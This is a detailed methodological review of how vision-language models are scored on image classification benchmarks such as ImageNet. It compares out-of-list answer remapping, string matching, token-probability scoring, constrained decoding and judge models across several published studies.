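| Model | Out-of-list answers | Correct after remapping, as reported | Correct after remapping, photographs with a valid label only |
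|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 271 | 83 (30.6%) | 49 of 237 (20.7%) |
| GPT-4o | 1,647 | 554 (33.6%) | 334 of 1,427 (23.4%) |
| Qwen3-VL | 3,290 | 1,275 (38.8%) | 950 of 2,965 (32.0%) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 8,364 | 3,720 (44.5%) | 3,148 of 7,792 (40.4%) |

GPT-4o's rate falls by ten points and LLaVA-OneVision's by four, because a larger share of GPT-4o's out-of-list answers were for photographs with no valid label. The reported rates therefore understate how much better remapping worked for LLaVA-OneVision.

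Photographs with no valid label count as correct both before and after remapping, so they don't affect how much it raises accuracy. But without them, strict accuracy on the corrected labels would be 0.8 points lower for GPT-4o and 2.1 points lower for LLaVA-OneVision. Volkov and colleagues have since stopped counting such photographs as correct. They relabelled all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set and excluded from the accuracy figures the 3.8% for which they found no valid label.

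Even the lower success rates are far above the roughly 0.1% expected from choosing randomly among 1,000 classes. Out-of-list answers clearly contain information about the photograph, and strict accuracy discards all of it. Remapping is also more practical than random fallback or answered-only accuracy. It doesn't use the reference label, so the museum in the earlier example could use it to label all of its own photographs.

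The main objection to remapping is that it hides abstentions, because even "I don't know" is mapped to a class. This can change GPT-4o's accuracy by at most 0.3 points here, but in a test with many refusals, remapping would turn them all into apparent classifications. Testers can avoid this by setting abstentions aside before remapping and reporting how many there were.

Another objection to remapping is that it changes what the test measures. LLaVA-OneVision's 43.4% reflects both how well it recognises objects and how well it follows an instruction to copy a name from a long list. Its 52.7% after remapping is the accuracy of the model and a text encoder together. The first figure is the one to use if the model's raw output will go into a program that accepts only exact names, but the second is better for comparing object recognition.

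### Several photographs in one request

The out-of-list rate also depends on how many photographs the tester sends in each request. Kisel and colleagues sent a sample of 625 photographs, one per class, to three models in requests of one, five or ten. They excluded InternVL3.5 because it accepts only one image at a time. Each cell gives strict accuracy on the original labels, followed by the number of out-of-list answers.

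| Model | One per request | Five per request | Ten per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9% (23) | 74.4% (27) | 74.2% (23) |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.0% (28) | 63.5% (44) | 64.2% (61) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% (168) | 34.9% (233) | 27.2% (258) |

LLaVA-OneVision lost more than a third of its correct answers when it received ten photographs at once. The losses were largest for photographs later in the request, though this comparison is rough because each position had only 62 or 63 photographs. Kisel and colleagues therefore sent it one photograph at a time in the main test, but sent ten at a time to GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, whose accuracy had hardly changed.

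Qwen3-VL's out-of-list answers, however, more than doubled, from 28 to 61. Its 10.5% rate in the main test is therefore partly due to the request size and isn't directly comparable with InternVL3.5's 0.9%, which comes from single-photograph requests. The two models might also have ranked differently under strict accuracy. On the sample of 625, Qwen3-VL got 406 right with one photograph per request and InternVL3.5 got 398, although a difference of eight could easily be due to chance.

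Answered-only accuracy can also mislead when the model and the photographs stay the same. With one photograph per request, 406 of Qwen3-VL's 597 listed answers were correct, or 68.0%. With ten, 401 of 564 were correct, or 71.1%. The larger requests produced fewer correct answers, but answered-only accuracy rose by three points because more of the wrong answers were outside the list and so weren't counted.

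GPT-4o's counts show no clear trend. GPT-4o doesn't always give the same answers even at temperature zero, so Kisel and colleagues repeated its test on the sample 31 times. It averaged 30.1 out-of-list answers per run and 74.7% accuracy. The three open models gave identical results each time.

The order of the photographs also affects accuracy and the number of out-of-list answers. In a larger sample of 6,250 photographs, Kisel and colleagues compared requests that mixed classes at random with requests that contained ten photographs of the same class. Grouping by class raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the original labels from 63.5% to 77.0% and cut its out-of-list answers from 734 to 470. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 75.8% to 86.0% and cut its out-of-list answers from 324 to 155.

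These gains are spurious. The models often gave all ten photographs the same label, so a few easy photographs could determine the answers for the rest. On the corrected labels, grouping raised accuracy by only 7.4 points for Qwen3-VL and 3.8 for GPT-4o. These smaller gains fit the explanation, since a model that repeats a label across a group will also match the original label where that label is wrong. ImageNet users often store the photographs in one folder per class, so a tester who reads the folders in order could accidentally inflate the results. Kisel and colleagues used random order in the main test.

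### Numbers in place of names

A tester can try to prevent out-of-list answers by numbering the classes and asking the model for a number. Kisel and colleagues tried this on the sample of 625. Their prompt paired each number with a class name, such as 0 with "tench", a fish.

| Model | Accuracy with names | Out-of-list answers | Accuracy with numbers | Out-of-list answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.24% | 23 | 70.24% | 0 |
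| InternVL3.5 | 63.68% | 6 | 57.60% | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 64.16% | 61 | 48.00% | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.56% | 168 | 7.68% | 0 |

When the models answered with numbers instead of names, three of the four gave no out-of-list answers, but all four became less accurate. LLaVA-OneVision's coverage rose from 73% to 100% while its accuracy fell by 35 points. It had to find the right name among 1,000 and then copy the number next to it, and a mistake at either step still produces a valid number, which counts as an ordinary wrong answer. A mistake in copying a name often produces text that isn't on the list, which the tester can count and sometimes repair.

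A low rate of non-answers therefore does not prove that a test measures recognition well. Kisel and colleagues chose to use class names in their main test because accuracy was higher and they could remap answers outside the list.

### Differences between the prompts

OpenAI's programming interface enforced the structure of GPT-4o's output, while the three open models had written instructions to return a JSON object with one numbered entry per photograph. This could help GPT-4o by preventing formatting errors. But the interface didn't restrict which class names GPT-4o could write, and GPT-4o gave answers outside the list more often than InternVL3.5 did.

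The prompts also differed in wording. GPT-4o was told to give the class that best represents the main subject and to choose the most relevant or dominant one, while the open models were told only to give a class name from the list. More than a third of the photographs have several valid labels, so an open model could follow its instructions on those and still name a minor object, which would usually count as an error under the original labels. Kisel and colleagues didn't test how much either difference contributed to GPT-4o's lead, so the comparison between GPT-4o and the open models is less secure than the effect of remapping on any one model.

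### Other tests and newer models

In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) gave several models a list of all possible classes and grouped the photographs to save money. Their test came before the one by Kisel and colleagues, who describe theirs as the first to put the full set of classes in the prompt. In the earlier test, GPT-4o scored 77.2% on ImageNet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 74.8% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.9%. GPT-4o's score was close to its 75.4% and 76.4% in the later test, even though the photographs and prompts differed.

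OpenAI's o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, scored only 55.9%. Its accuracy improved with fewer photographs per request, as LLaVA-OneVision's did. Ramachandran and colleagues report a single accuracy for each model and dataset, with no separate count of out-of-list answers, so their results don't show whether o4-mini's errors were wrong classes from the list or answers outside it.

All of these models are now old. Kisel and colleagues considered GPT-5 but used GPT-4o because problems with OpenAI's programming interface made GPT-5 hard to test reliably. The group's later study, by Volkov and colleagues, includes GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemma 4, but only in the open-world format, where the prompt contains no list of classes. *Aiming for Perfect ImageNet-1K*, from the Visual Recognition Group at CTU Prague, describes the longer project that includes this study and began with an analysis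 of ImageNet's flaws. The project has not yet produced out-of-list rates for newer models.

The closest evidence comes from a different task. *Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models to describe products in photographs using a fixed set of labels. GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, used labels outside the set most often, in 2.78% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 0.70%, or 35 cases. When it could reason first, the number fell to 3, but its accuracy hardly changed, at 53.4% compared with 53.2%.

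The drop from 35 cases to 3 is too small to change accuracy much under any counting rule. It also suggests that following the list and recognising what is in the photograph are largely separate abilities, as do the results for numbered classes. These rates can't replace a new test with 1,000 ImageNet names, because the task and the permitted labels are different.

### Restricting the model to the list

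Another way to avoid out-of-list answers is to prevent the model from generating them. Kisel and colleagues rejected this approach because the method of Zhang and colleagues is so slow, but newer methods are much faster. The method in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) stores the permitted names as a tree of tokens, called a trie. At each step, the model can choose only tokens that continue at least one permitted name. After "lens", for example, it might be allowed to choose "cap" but not "hood". The model still generates only one answer, which is always on the list.

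The researchers tested this on text classification, with 24 combinations of model and dataset. The restricted models always gave a valid label and had the highest accuracy in 21 combinations. In the other three, all with strong models, unrestricted output was 1 to 5 points more accurate. Without the restriction, at least 95% of the labels were valid in only 8 combinations. The results may not carry over to photographs, but they show that cost is no longer a good reason to reject the approach for open models. Testers who can reach a model only through a company's API may not be able to control its tokens this way.

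In *You May Speak Freely* (2025), the model first describes the object in its own words. It then receives that description and the class list, without the photograph, and must choose a listed name. Like remapping, this second step matches a free answer to a class name, but it uses the language model instead of a text encoder. The step adds little computing time on many datasets, because the first or second token is often enough to identify the name.

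Both methods remove the option to abstain, so a multimodal model restricted in this way always returns a label, as older classifiers do.

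## Searching the answer for the correct class name

A simpler rule is to search each answer for the correct class name and count the answer as correct if the name appears anywhere in it. This requires neither a text encoder nor control over the model's tokens. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) used this rule in a well-known comparison of multimodal and CLIP-type models on ImageNet, *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* Of the multimodal models given the class list in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 60.6%. The best CLIP-type model scored 79.2%.

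The tests covered ten multimodal models, three commercial and seven open, and two CLIP-type models, CLIP-L and EVA-G. The datasets were ImageNet, Caltech101 (mostly everyday objects), Flowers102 (102 kinds of flower) and Stanford Cars (196 kinds of car). The two CLIP-type models classified better, which was surprising because several of the multimodal models contain one of them. The LLaVA models, for example, use CLIP-L as their vision encoder, the network that turns the photograph into vectors.

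The table compares open-world and closed-world accuracy. CLIP-type models always need a list.

| Model | ImageNet, no list | ImageNet, with list | Stanford Cars, no list | Stanford Cars, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.5% | 60.6% | 0.1% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 39.2% | 56.0% | 0.1% | 66.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 53.6% | 51.1% | 0.3% | 45.1% |
| CLIP-L | – | 74.8% | – | 77.5% |
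| EVA-G | – | 79.2% | – | 90.2% |

Kisel and colleagues describe this work as limited to 100 classes. That was the longest list in a separate experiment on list length, but the three commercial models also have closed-world results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The open models have no such results because most of them couldn't take a prompt with that many names.

### Errors in both directions

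The rule rejects correct answers that use different words. If the class is "sofa", the answer "couch" counts as wrong. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* adds the example of "labrador", which counts as wrong if the class is "labrador dog".

Searching for the exact class name can greatly distort scores on Stanford Cars, where the names include the make, model and year, as in "BMW M3 Coupe 2012". The answer "2012 BMW M3 coupe" has the same words in a different order, so the search fails. Without a list of the class names, none of the ten multimodal models scored above 0.3% on this dataset. With the list, the three commercial models scored between 45% and 67%. The list narrows the choice and shows the expected wording, but it can't provide a model with knowledge of what the cars look like.

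The rule also accepts wrong answers. "Trash can" counts as correct for a photograph of a can, and "a bottle cap, not a lens cap" counts as correct for the lens-cap photograph. If the program ignores word boundaries, "red fox" counts as correct for a photograph of an ox.

Searching for the correct class name benefits hedged answers most. The answer "A lens cap, a bottle cap or a swimming cap" would be marked correct for a photograph of any of the three. A model that always named its five best guesses would get credit whenever one of them was right, while a CLIP-type model gets only one guess. A model that copied the whole class list from the prompt would score 100%.

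Longer answers also have more chances to include the right name. When Zhang and colleagues added "let's think step by step" to the closed-world prompt, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an open research model, rose from 10.2% to 18.1% on Flowers102. The reasoning and the extra flower names may each have contributed, but the rule can't separate their effects.

A tester can reduce these problems by searching for every class name instead of only the correct one. An answer with one listed name gets that label, an answer with several counts as hedged, and an answer with none counts as a non-answer. The program must use the longest match, so that "trash can" doesn't also count as "can". Like remapping, this version works without the reference label, which the original rule needs.

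The two kinds of error push accuracy in opposite directions, so the net effect has to be measured. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* scored the same free-form answers by string search and with a language model as judge. On everyday objects and scenes, LLaVA-1.5 got 34.6% by string search and 63.1% from the judge. The 63.1% is probably too high, because the judge also accepted some answers that were correct but too general. The scoring method also affected the ranking. A simple baseline that retrieves the closest caption from a database beat most of the 13 multimodal models by string search, but the judge's scores favored the multimodal models.

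### What the synonym check leaves open

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the scores were low because the models answered with synonyms of the class names. Counting synonyms as correct raised open-world accuracy by 1.7 to 3.3 points, far too little to close the gap with the CLIP-type models.

This check can still miss correct answers, because a list of synonyms won't include every correct description or change in word order. It also can't detect wrong or hedged answers that the rule accepts, because adding acceptable names can only raise a score. The check didn't cover the closed-world answers, including those used to calculate GPT-4 Turbo's 60.6%, though synonyms should matter less when the prompt supplies the names.

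Kisel and colleagues blame string matching for the weak open-world results in earlier work. When they matched free-form answers to classes by meaning, two of their four models did better without a list of class names than with one. They slightly overstate the earlier study's finding when they say that open-world accuracy was always lower. In that study, Claude 3 Opus scored 2.5 points higher on ImageNet without the list.

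### BLIP-2's score below chance

The clearest sign of trouble is a below-chance score from BLIP-2, an open model from Salesforce. Zhang and colleagues gave models shorter lists, each containing the correct ImageNet class and others drawn at random. With two classes to choose from, BLIP-2 scored 14.3%, although guessing would give 50%.

| Classes in the prompt | Accuracy from guessing | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP-L |
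|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 14.3% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 20% | 11.9% | 92.3% | 99.2% |
| 20 | 5% | 8.0% | 82.0% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 5.5% | 46.6% | 92.7% |

A model that recognized nothing in the photographs and named one of the two classes at random would be right half the time, so poor recognition can't explain BLIP-2's score of 14.3%. To score that low while always naming exactly one of the two classes, BLIP-2 would have to pick the wrong one for 85.7% of the photographs, which would require some ability to tell which one was right. Carefully chosen wrong options can mislead a model into picking the wrong class more often than the right one, but these were chosen at random. A habit of naming the first option wouldn't explain the score either if the order was random, as it was in the main closed-world test.

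The likelier explanation is that most outputs named neither class. Let a be the share of outputs that name at least one option, and p the share of those that count as correct:

accuracy = a × p

If BLIP-2 did at least as well as guessing when it named an option, its accuracy on those outputs, p, was at least 0.5. The share of outputs that named an option, a, was then at most 0.143 / 0.5 = 28.6%, so at least 71% named neither option. If p was 0.9, 84% named neither. These outputs could be synonyms, descriptions, unrelated text or empty strings. The rule scores them all the same as a wrong choice.

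BLIP-2 also did better on ImageNet without any options, where its open-world accuracy was 25.3%, than when it was given two names, one of them correct. This version had not been trained to follow instructions and may not have treated the prompt as a choice.

BLIP-2's internal features contained much more information than its answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal features as input and leaves the model unchanged. The probe reached 80.3% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Because it was trained on labeled ImageNet photographs, its score doesn't measure how well BLIP-2 could have done by answering differently. But the score rules out the possibility that the model had lost the visual information needed to tell two random classes apart.

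A score below chance is a useful warning sign of non-answers, but a higher score does not rule them out. With 20 options, BLIP-2's accuracy fell further, to 8.0%, but this is still above the 5% expected from guessing, so the earlier calculation gives no minimum share of non-answers.

In a large test, a score can be noticeably below chance even when there are many classes. Stanford Cars has 196 class names and 8,041 photographs, so guessing among the names would give about 41 correct answers. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 model had the full list in its prompt and scored 0.0%, which means at most four correct answers. If it was at least as accurate as guessing when it named a listed car, at least 90% of its outputs contained no listed name.

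Unmatched answers can also distort comparisons between good scores. Zhang and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5's error rate was 7.3 times CLIP-L's with 100 classes and 23.9 times with two, and conclude that the relative gap widens as the list gets shorter. But LLaVA-1.5 missed only 5.7% of the photographs in the two-class test, and a few synonyms or unreadable answers could account for much of that error. CLIP-L has no unmatched answers because it always returns a listed class.

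### Scoring each class name by its probability

In a talk on their paper, Zhang and colleagues explain that a model asked for a class name may write a synonym instead. To avoid this, they also tried calculating the probability the model assigns to each class name as the answer and picking the most probable one, rather than using a written answer.

A name such as "lens cap" consists of several tokens, so the program combines their probabilities. If x is the image, q is the prompt and c is a class name with tokens c₁ to c_T, the score is:

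s(c | x, q) = Σ log P(c_t | x, q, c₁, …, c_(t−1)), for t = 1, …, T

label(x) = argmax over c of s(c | x, q)

The model may score "couch" above "sofa", but the photograph gets the right label if "sofa" scores highest among the listed names. There are no refusals, hedges or out-of-list answers, because the model doesn't write an answer.

Summing the log probabilities of a class name's tokens puts long names at a disadvantage, since each extra token lowers the name's probability. If a model gives "lens" a probability of 0.10 and then "cap" 0.80, "lens cap" has a probability of 0.08 and ranks below "cup" at 0.09. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens reverses the order, because the average for "lens cap" corresponds to a probability of 0.28 per token. But averaging can favor long names whose later tokens are easy to predict.

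Zhang and colleagues tried both versions. They also used classifier-free guidance, which corrects for names that the model finds likely whatever the photograph shows:

guided score = t × s(c | x, q) + (1 − t) × s(c | q)

The second term is the score without the image. When t is greater than 1, this term has a negative weight, so a name scores lower the more likely it is from the prompt alone.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, ImageNet | LLaVA-1.5, Stanford Cars | BLIP-2, ImageNet | BLIP-2, Stanford Cars |
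|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the free answer | 22.8% | 0.0% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Probability, sum | 34.8% | 26.7% | 21.0% | 48.8% |
| Probability, average | 35.3% | 18.2% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Probability, average with guidance | 47.6% | 48.8% | 38.7% | 69.2% |

On ImageNet, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 22.8% to 35.3%, and to 47.6% with guidance. On Stanford Cars, BLIP-2's score rose from 0.0% to 69.2%, so its original score gave almost no information about whether the model could tell cars apart.

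This method also involves arbitrary choices. On Stanford Cars, BLIP-2 scored 48.8% with the sum and 1.2% with the average. On ImageNet, BLIP-2 scored lower with both versions without guidance than with the string search. Testers who use probabilities instead of written answers therefore still have to report which version they used.

Another drawback is the amount of computation, because the model has to process every class name separately for each photograph. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a random sample of 1,000 photographs from each dataset. This leaves a margin of error of about three points on LLaVA-1.5's ImageNet scores, much smaller than the gains. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which companies may not provide for their models.

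*ReForm-Eval* (2023), a benchmark that turned existing datasets into multiple-choice questions, shows that the scoring method can also change how models rank. It scored 16 open models both by the option letter they wrote and by the probability they gave each option. The table gives results for a group of tasks that includes ImageNet classification and scene recognition.

| Model | Written answer | Most probable option |
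|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, version with an instruction-trained language model | 69.4% | 60.7% |
| LLaVA, early version | 28.7% | 61.0% |

BLIP-2 led by 41 points on written answers, but the two models were practically tied on probabilities. The researchers warn that models of the time might leave out the required letter, and include an example of the right format in the prompt to help prevent this. This BLIP-2 used a different language model from the version that scored 14.3%, which suggests that the low score came from how that version answered and not from BLIP-2's overall design.

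### Training data as an explanation for the gap

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the low accuracy is mainly caused by the training data. They think the models have the information they need but weren't trained on enough images paired with the class names to express it.

LLaVA-1.5 was more accurate on ImageNet classes whose names appeared more often in its training data. It got 82.7% on classes with more than 10,000 occurrences and 3.0% on classes with fewer than ten. CLIP-L's accuracy showed no such pattern, so the rare classes weren't simply harder to recognize. Further training on ImageNet raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy to 85.7%, about the same as CLIP-L with a classifier trained on the same data.

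These results strongly suggest that more data would raise the scores, but they don't show that only recognition improved. A model is also more likely to write a name it has often seen in training. If it recognizes a sofa but answers "couch" because it has mostly seen that word, a string search for "sofa" records a failure on a rare class name. The extra training used the exact class names as answers, so it taught the model the wording that the scoring program searches for. Repeating the frequency analysis with probability scores would help separate improved recognition from learned wording.

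The probability scores show roughly how much the scoring method matters. On ImageNet, LLaVA-1.5's written answers were 52 points behind CLIP-L. Scoring by probability removed about a quarter of that gap, and adding guidance removed nearly half. These shares may overstate how much string matching lowered the scores, because the written answers came from a test without a class list, while the probability method chose among 1,000 names. Both the list and the scoring method made a difference on Caltech101, where a written closed-world test was possible. LLaVA-1.5 scored 47.1% there without the list, 62.1% with it and 85.6% with guided probabilities.

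Even with guidance, LLaVA-1.5 was 27 points behind CLIP-L on ImageNet, and string matching can't explain the remaining gap. It is also unlikely to explain most of GPT-4 Turbo's 18.6-point gap with EVA-G. For that, the search would have to miss a correct answer for nearly one photograph in five, even though the prompt contained the right name. GPT-4o, a later model, gave out-of-list answers for only 5.3% of the photographs in the test by Kisel and colleagues, and remapping made few of those correct.

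Zhang and colleagues also tested recognition without requiring class names in the answer, using 2,000 four-option questions about objects in ImageNet photographs, such as where an animal comes from. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia pages about the classes, without naming the object. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4 could answer when told the class name and failed to guess without it. Given the photograph instead of the class name, GPT-4 Turbo got 61.2% right. Training LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet together with its original data raised its score from 38.0% to 49.8%. The answers were letters, so this gain can't come from learning the exact class names used in a string search. The results support the view that the models had a real weakness in recognition and that more data reduced it.

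The gap was much smaller in the later test by Kisel and colleagues. After remapping, GPT-4o was 7.7 points behind the best CLIP-type model on the original ImageNet labels and 4.8 points behind on the corrected ones. The models and photographs differed from those in the 2024 test, so the smaller gap can't be credited to better scoring alone.

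## Open answers matched by meaning

A tester can accept answers such as "couch" for "sofa" by comparing meaning instead of spelling. A text encoder can find the class name closest in meaning to the answer, or a second language model can judge whether the answer fits the reference label. Changing the encoder or judge can change a model's measured accuracy by several percentage points.

### Finding the nearest class name

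A text encoder gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The tester first encodes every class name, usually inside several phrases such as "a photo of a lens cap", and averages the vectors for each class. The tester then encodes the model's answer and gives it the class whose vector has the highest cosine with its own:

label(a) = argmax over k of cos(e(a), e(k)), for k = 1, …, K

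Here a is the answer, K is the number of classes and e is the encoder. The table applies this to the lens-cap photograph, with only three classes and invented similarity values.

| Answer | "lens cap" | "reflex camera" | "bottle cap" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "black cap for a camera lens" | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.67 | lens cap |
| "camera lens" | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.48 | lens cap |
| "Nikon camera accessory" | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.35 | reflex camera |
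| "I don't know" | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.23 | bottle cap |

"Camera lens" gets the right label by a margin of only 0.02, so another encoder could easily reverse the result. "Nikon camera accessory" may be a true description, but it gets the wrong label by a wide margin. A tester could treat answers as unmatched when their highest similarity is below 0.5. This rule would exclude "I don't know" but still accept the wrong label for "Nikon camera accessory".

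### ImageNet without a class list

Kisel and colleagues used this method for an open-world test on the same 31,250 photographs as their closed-world test. They asked the models for the most specific label possible and discouraged words like "dog" and "bird" when the photograph allowed a more precise name. The exception was PaliGemma 2, which got its standard instruction to describe the image. This may partly explain its low score. The table gives accuracy on the original labels. The closed-world figures include the remapping of out-of-list answers.

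| Model | Open world | Closed world, remapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 52.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2% | 64.3% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1% | – |

LLaVA-OneVision is nearly 12 points behind InternVL3.5 with the class list and almost 3 points ahead without it. It also leads on the corrected labels, by 70.6% to 68.2%. The long list probably helps InternVL3.5, which nearly always copies a name from it, but hinders LLaVA-OneVision. The open-world test measures both recognition and how well a model's wording suits the encoder.

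GPT-4o's lead over Qwen3-VL shrinks from 9.7 points with the list of class names to 2.2 without it. Kisel and colleagues conclude that the advantage of closed-source models largely disappears in open-world tests, but the size of GPT-4o's lead in these tests depends on the encoder used to match answers to classes.

### Six ways to encode the same answers

Kisel and colleagues compared three encoders, each with and without phrase templates for the class names. The encoders were Sentence-BERT, an older general-purpose encoder; SigLIP 2's text encoder, which was trained on pairs of images and captions; and Qwen3-Embedding, which comes from the same family as Qwen3-VL. They used the same model answers in every comparison.

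| Encoder | LLaVA-OneVision | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's lead over Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 55.72% | 51.94% | 57.65% | 64.14% | 6.5 points |
| Sentence-BERT, templates | 56.57% | 53.11% | 60.35% | 64.84% | 4.5 points |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 57.56% | 53.72% | 59.28% | 63.91% | 4.6 points |
| Qwen3-Embedding, templates | 62.00% | 59.23% | 68.74% | 70.32% | 1.6 points |
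| SigLIP 2 | 59.40% | 55.25% | 59.27% | 67.42% | 8.2 points |
| SigLIP 2, templates | 61.98% | 58.91% | 65.82% | 70.92% | 5.1 points |

Qwen3-VL's accuracy ranges from 57.65% to 68.74%. Templates alone add 9.5 points to its score with Qwen3-Embedding. In every row, GPT-4o comes first and LLaVA-OneVision beats InternVL3.5. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL swap ranks when the encoder is SigLIP 2 without templates, where only 0.13 points separate them.

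With templates, Qwen3-VL scores 2.9 points higher using Qwen3-Embedding than using SigLIP 2. It may benefit from an encoder of its own family, perhaps because the two use similar wording. But InternVL3.5, which is also built on a Qwen3 language model, gains only 0.3 points from the same change, so a shared family can't fully explain Qwen3-VL's gain.

For their main results, Kisel and colleagues scored each model with the encoder that gave it the highest accuracy on the test. This was SigLIP 2 for GPT-4o and PaliGemma 2, and Qwen3-Embedding for the other three. The argument for this is that a poor match comes from the encoder, so each model should be scored with the encoder that matches its answers best. However, choosing the highest of several scores favours lucky results. Luck can add very little with 31,250 photographs and six options, but it could matter in a small test.

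A more serious problem is that the models are no longer scored with the same encoder. GPT-4o's published lead of 2.2 points compares its score under SigLIP 2 with Qwen3-VL's under Qwen3-Embedding. When both models are scored with the same templated encoder, the lead is 1.6, 4.5 or 5.1 points, depending on the encoder. A tester could use separate photographs to choose one encoder for every model, or publish the results for all the encoders, as Kisel and colleagues did in their supplement.

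### Four measures of the same answers

A judge model gets the reference label and the answer, usually without the photograph, and decides whether they match. It can recognise synonyms and ignore extra words without any list of class names. But it needs the reference label, so the museum in the earlier example couldn't use it to label new photographs. It also can't detect when the reference label is wrong.

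The broadest comparison of judges with other measures is *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, which tested 13 open models from eight families on ten datasets with about 84,000 images. The datasets fall into four groups:

- Common categories: Caltech101 (objects) and SUN397 (places).
- Unusual categories: DTD (textures), UCF101 (human actions) and EuroSAT (satellite images).
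- Fine-grained categories: Flowers102, Food101 and OxfordPets.
- Very fine-grained categories: Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft, which distinguish individual car and aircraft models.

Conti and colleagues scored every answer in four ways. Text inclusion searches the answer for the reference label as a string. For Llama inclusion, a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, judges the answer right or wrong. Semantic similarity is the cosine between the Sentence-BERT vectors of the whole answer and the reference label. Concept similarity splits the answer into parts and scores the part closest to the label. The two similarity scores don't measure accuracy, because they don't check whether the answer is closer to another class than to the reference label.

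The measures differ most on cars and aircraft. In the table, the number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, and the similarities are multiplied by 100.

| Model | Text inclusion | Llama inclusion | Semantic similarity | Concept similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.0% | 76.7% | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| Idefics2 8B | 0.0% | 67.0% | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 12.9% | 60.7% | 45.1 | 62.3 |
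| InternVL2 8B | 2.3% | 32.5% | 36.0 | 49.4 |

LLaVA-OneVision 7B ranks first of the 13 models according to the judge and last by concept similarity. Qwen2-VL 2B ranks first on the other three measures but sixth according to the judge. LLaVA-OneVision's 76.7% exceeds the 69.2% accuracy of SigLIP, which chose from the correct list of names. LLaVA-OneVision probably scored higher because it often gave answers such as "car" or "airplane", which the judge accepted, while SigLIP had to identify the exact model.

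Wordy answers score lower on semantic similarity. On Caltech101, InstructBLIP, an older open model, scored 71.5 and InternVL2 8B scored 50.1, but the judge accepted almost the same share of their answers, 76.8% and 77.2%. Concept similarity largely avoids this problem, but a longer answer has more parts that might match. In a further test on five datasets, Conti and colleagues asked the models to describe the image, which raised the share of LLaVA-OneVision 7B's answers counted as both correct and specific by 19.8 points. The descriptions may have included the right object among several others, as a list of guesses would.

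The ranking of commercial models also depends on the scoring method. On a subset of the datasets, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.3% and the open Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 71.5% when the judge graded the answers. When answers were scored by text inclusion, Qwen2.5-VL led 45.0% to 39.0%.

### Answers that are correct but too general

"Bird" is a true answer for a photograph of an albatross, but it doesn't identify the class. Conti and colleagues separate such answers from other errors by combining the judge's verdict with concept similarity. An answer counts as specific if its concept similarity is above 0.6, a threshold they call arbitrary.

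| Group | Judge's verdict | Concept similarity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and specific | Right | High | "mobile phone" for "cellphone" |
| Correct but generic | Right | Low | "food" for "Caesar salad" |
| Wrong but specific | Wrong | High | "pasta salad" for "Caesar salad" |
| Wrong and generic | Wrong | Low | "sofa" for "dalmatian" |

The similarity score is a rough guide to how specific an answer is. A scientific name could score low against the common name and be counted as generic, even though the two are exact synonyms. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Sentence-BERT similarity falls as a correct name becomes more general. The rank correlation was only 0.25 for species and 0.31 for a broader set of categories, where 1 is perfect agreement.

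Some answers classed as wrong are also true of the photograph. Conti and colleagues ran RAM++, an image-tagging model, on the photographs and found that roughly 30% to 60% of the wrong answers closely matched one of its tags. In these cases the tested model had probably named a different object in the picture, although RAM++ makes errors too.

*Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, gives general answers. A much larger Llama model, used as the judge, graded 39.4% of Qwen's answers about flowers, food and pets as generic, and 74.5% of those about cars and aircraft. Of these car and aircraft answers, 4.0% were at least as specific as the reference label and 8.1% were wrong. Qwen's accuracy on cars and aircraft could therefore be 4% or about 92%, depending on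 what counts as correct.

A model that gives a general answer may still be able to give a more specific one. Angheben and colleagues sampled 64 answers per photograph and kept the best. The share of answers that matched the reference label or were more specific rose from 39.5% to 74.2% on flowers, food and pets. The higher figure overstates what the model knows, because picking the best answer requires the reference label and 64 attempts allow for lucky guesses.

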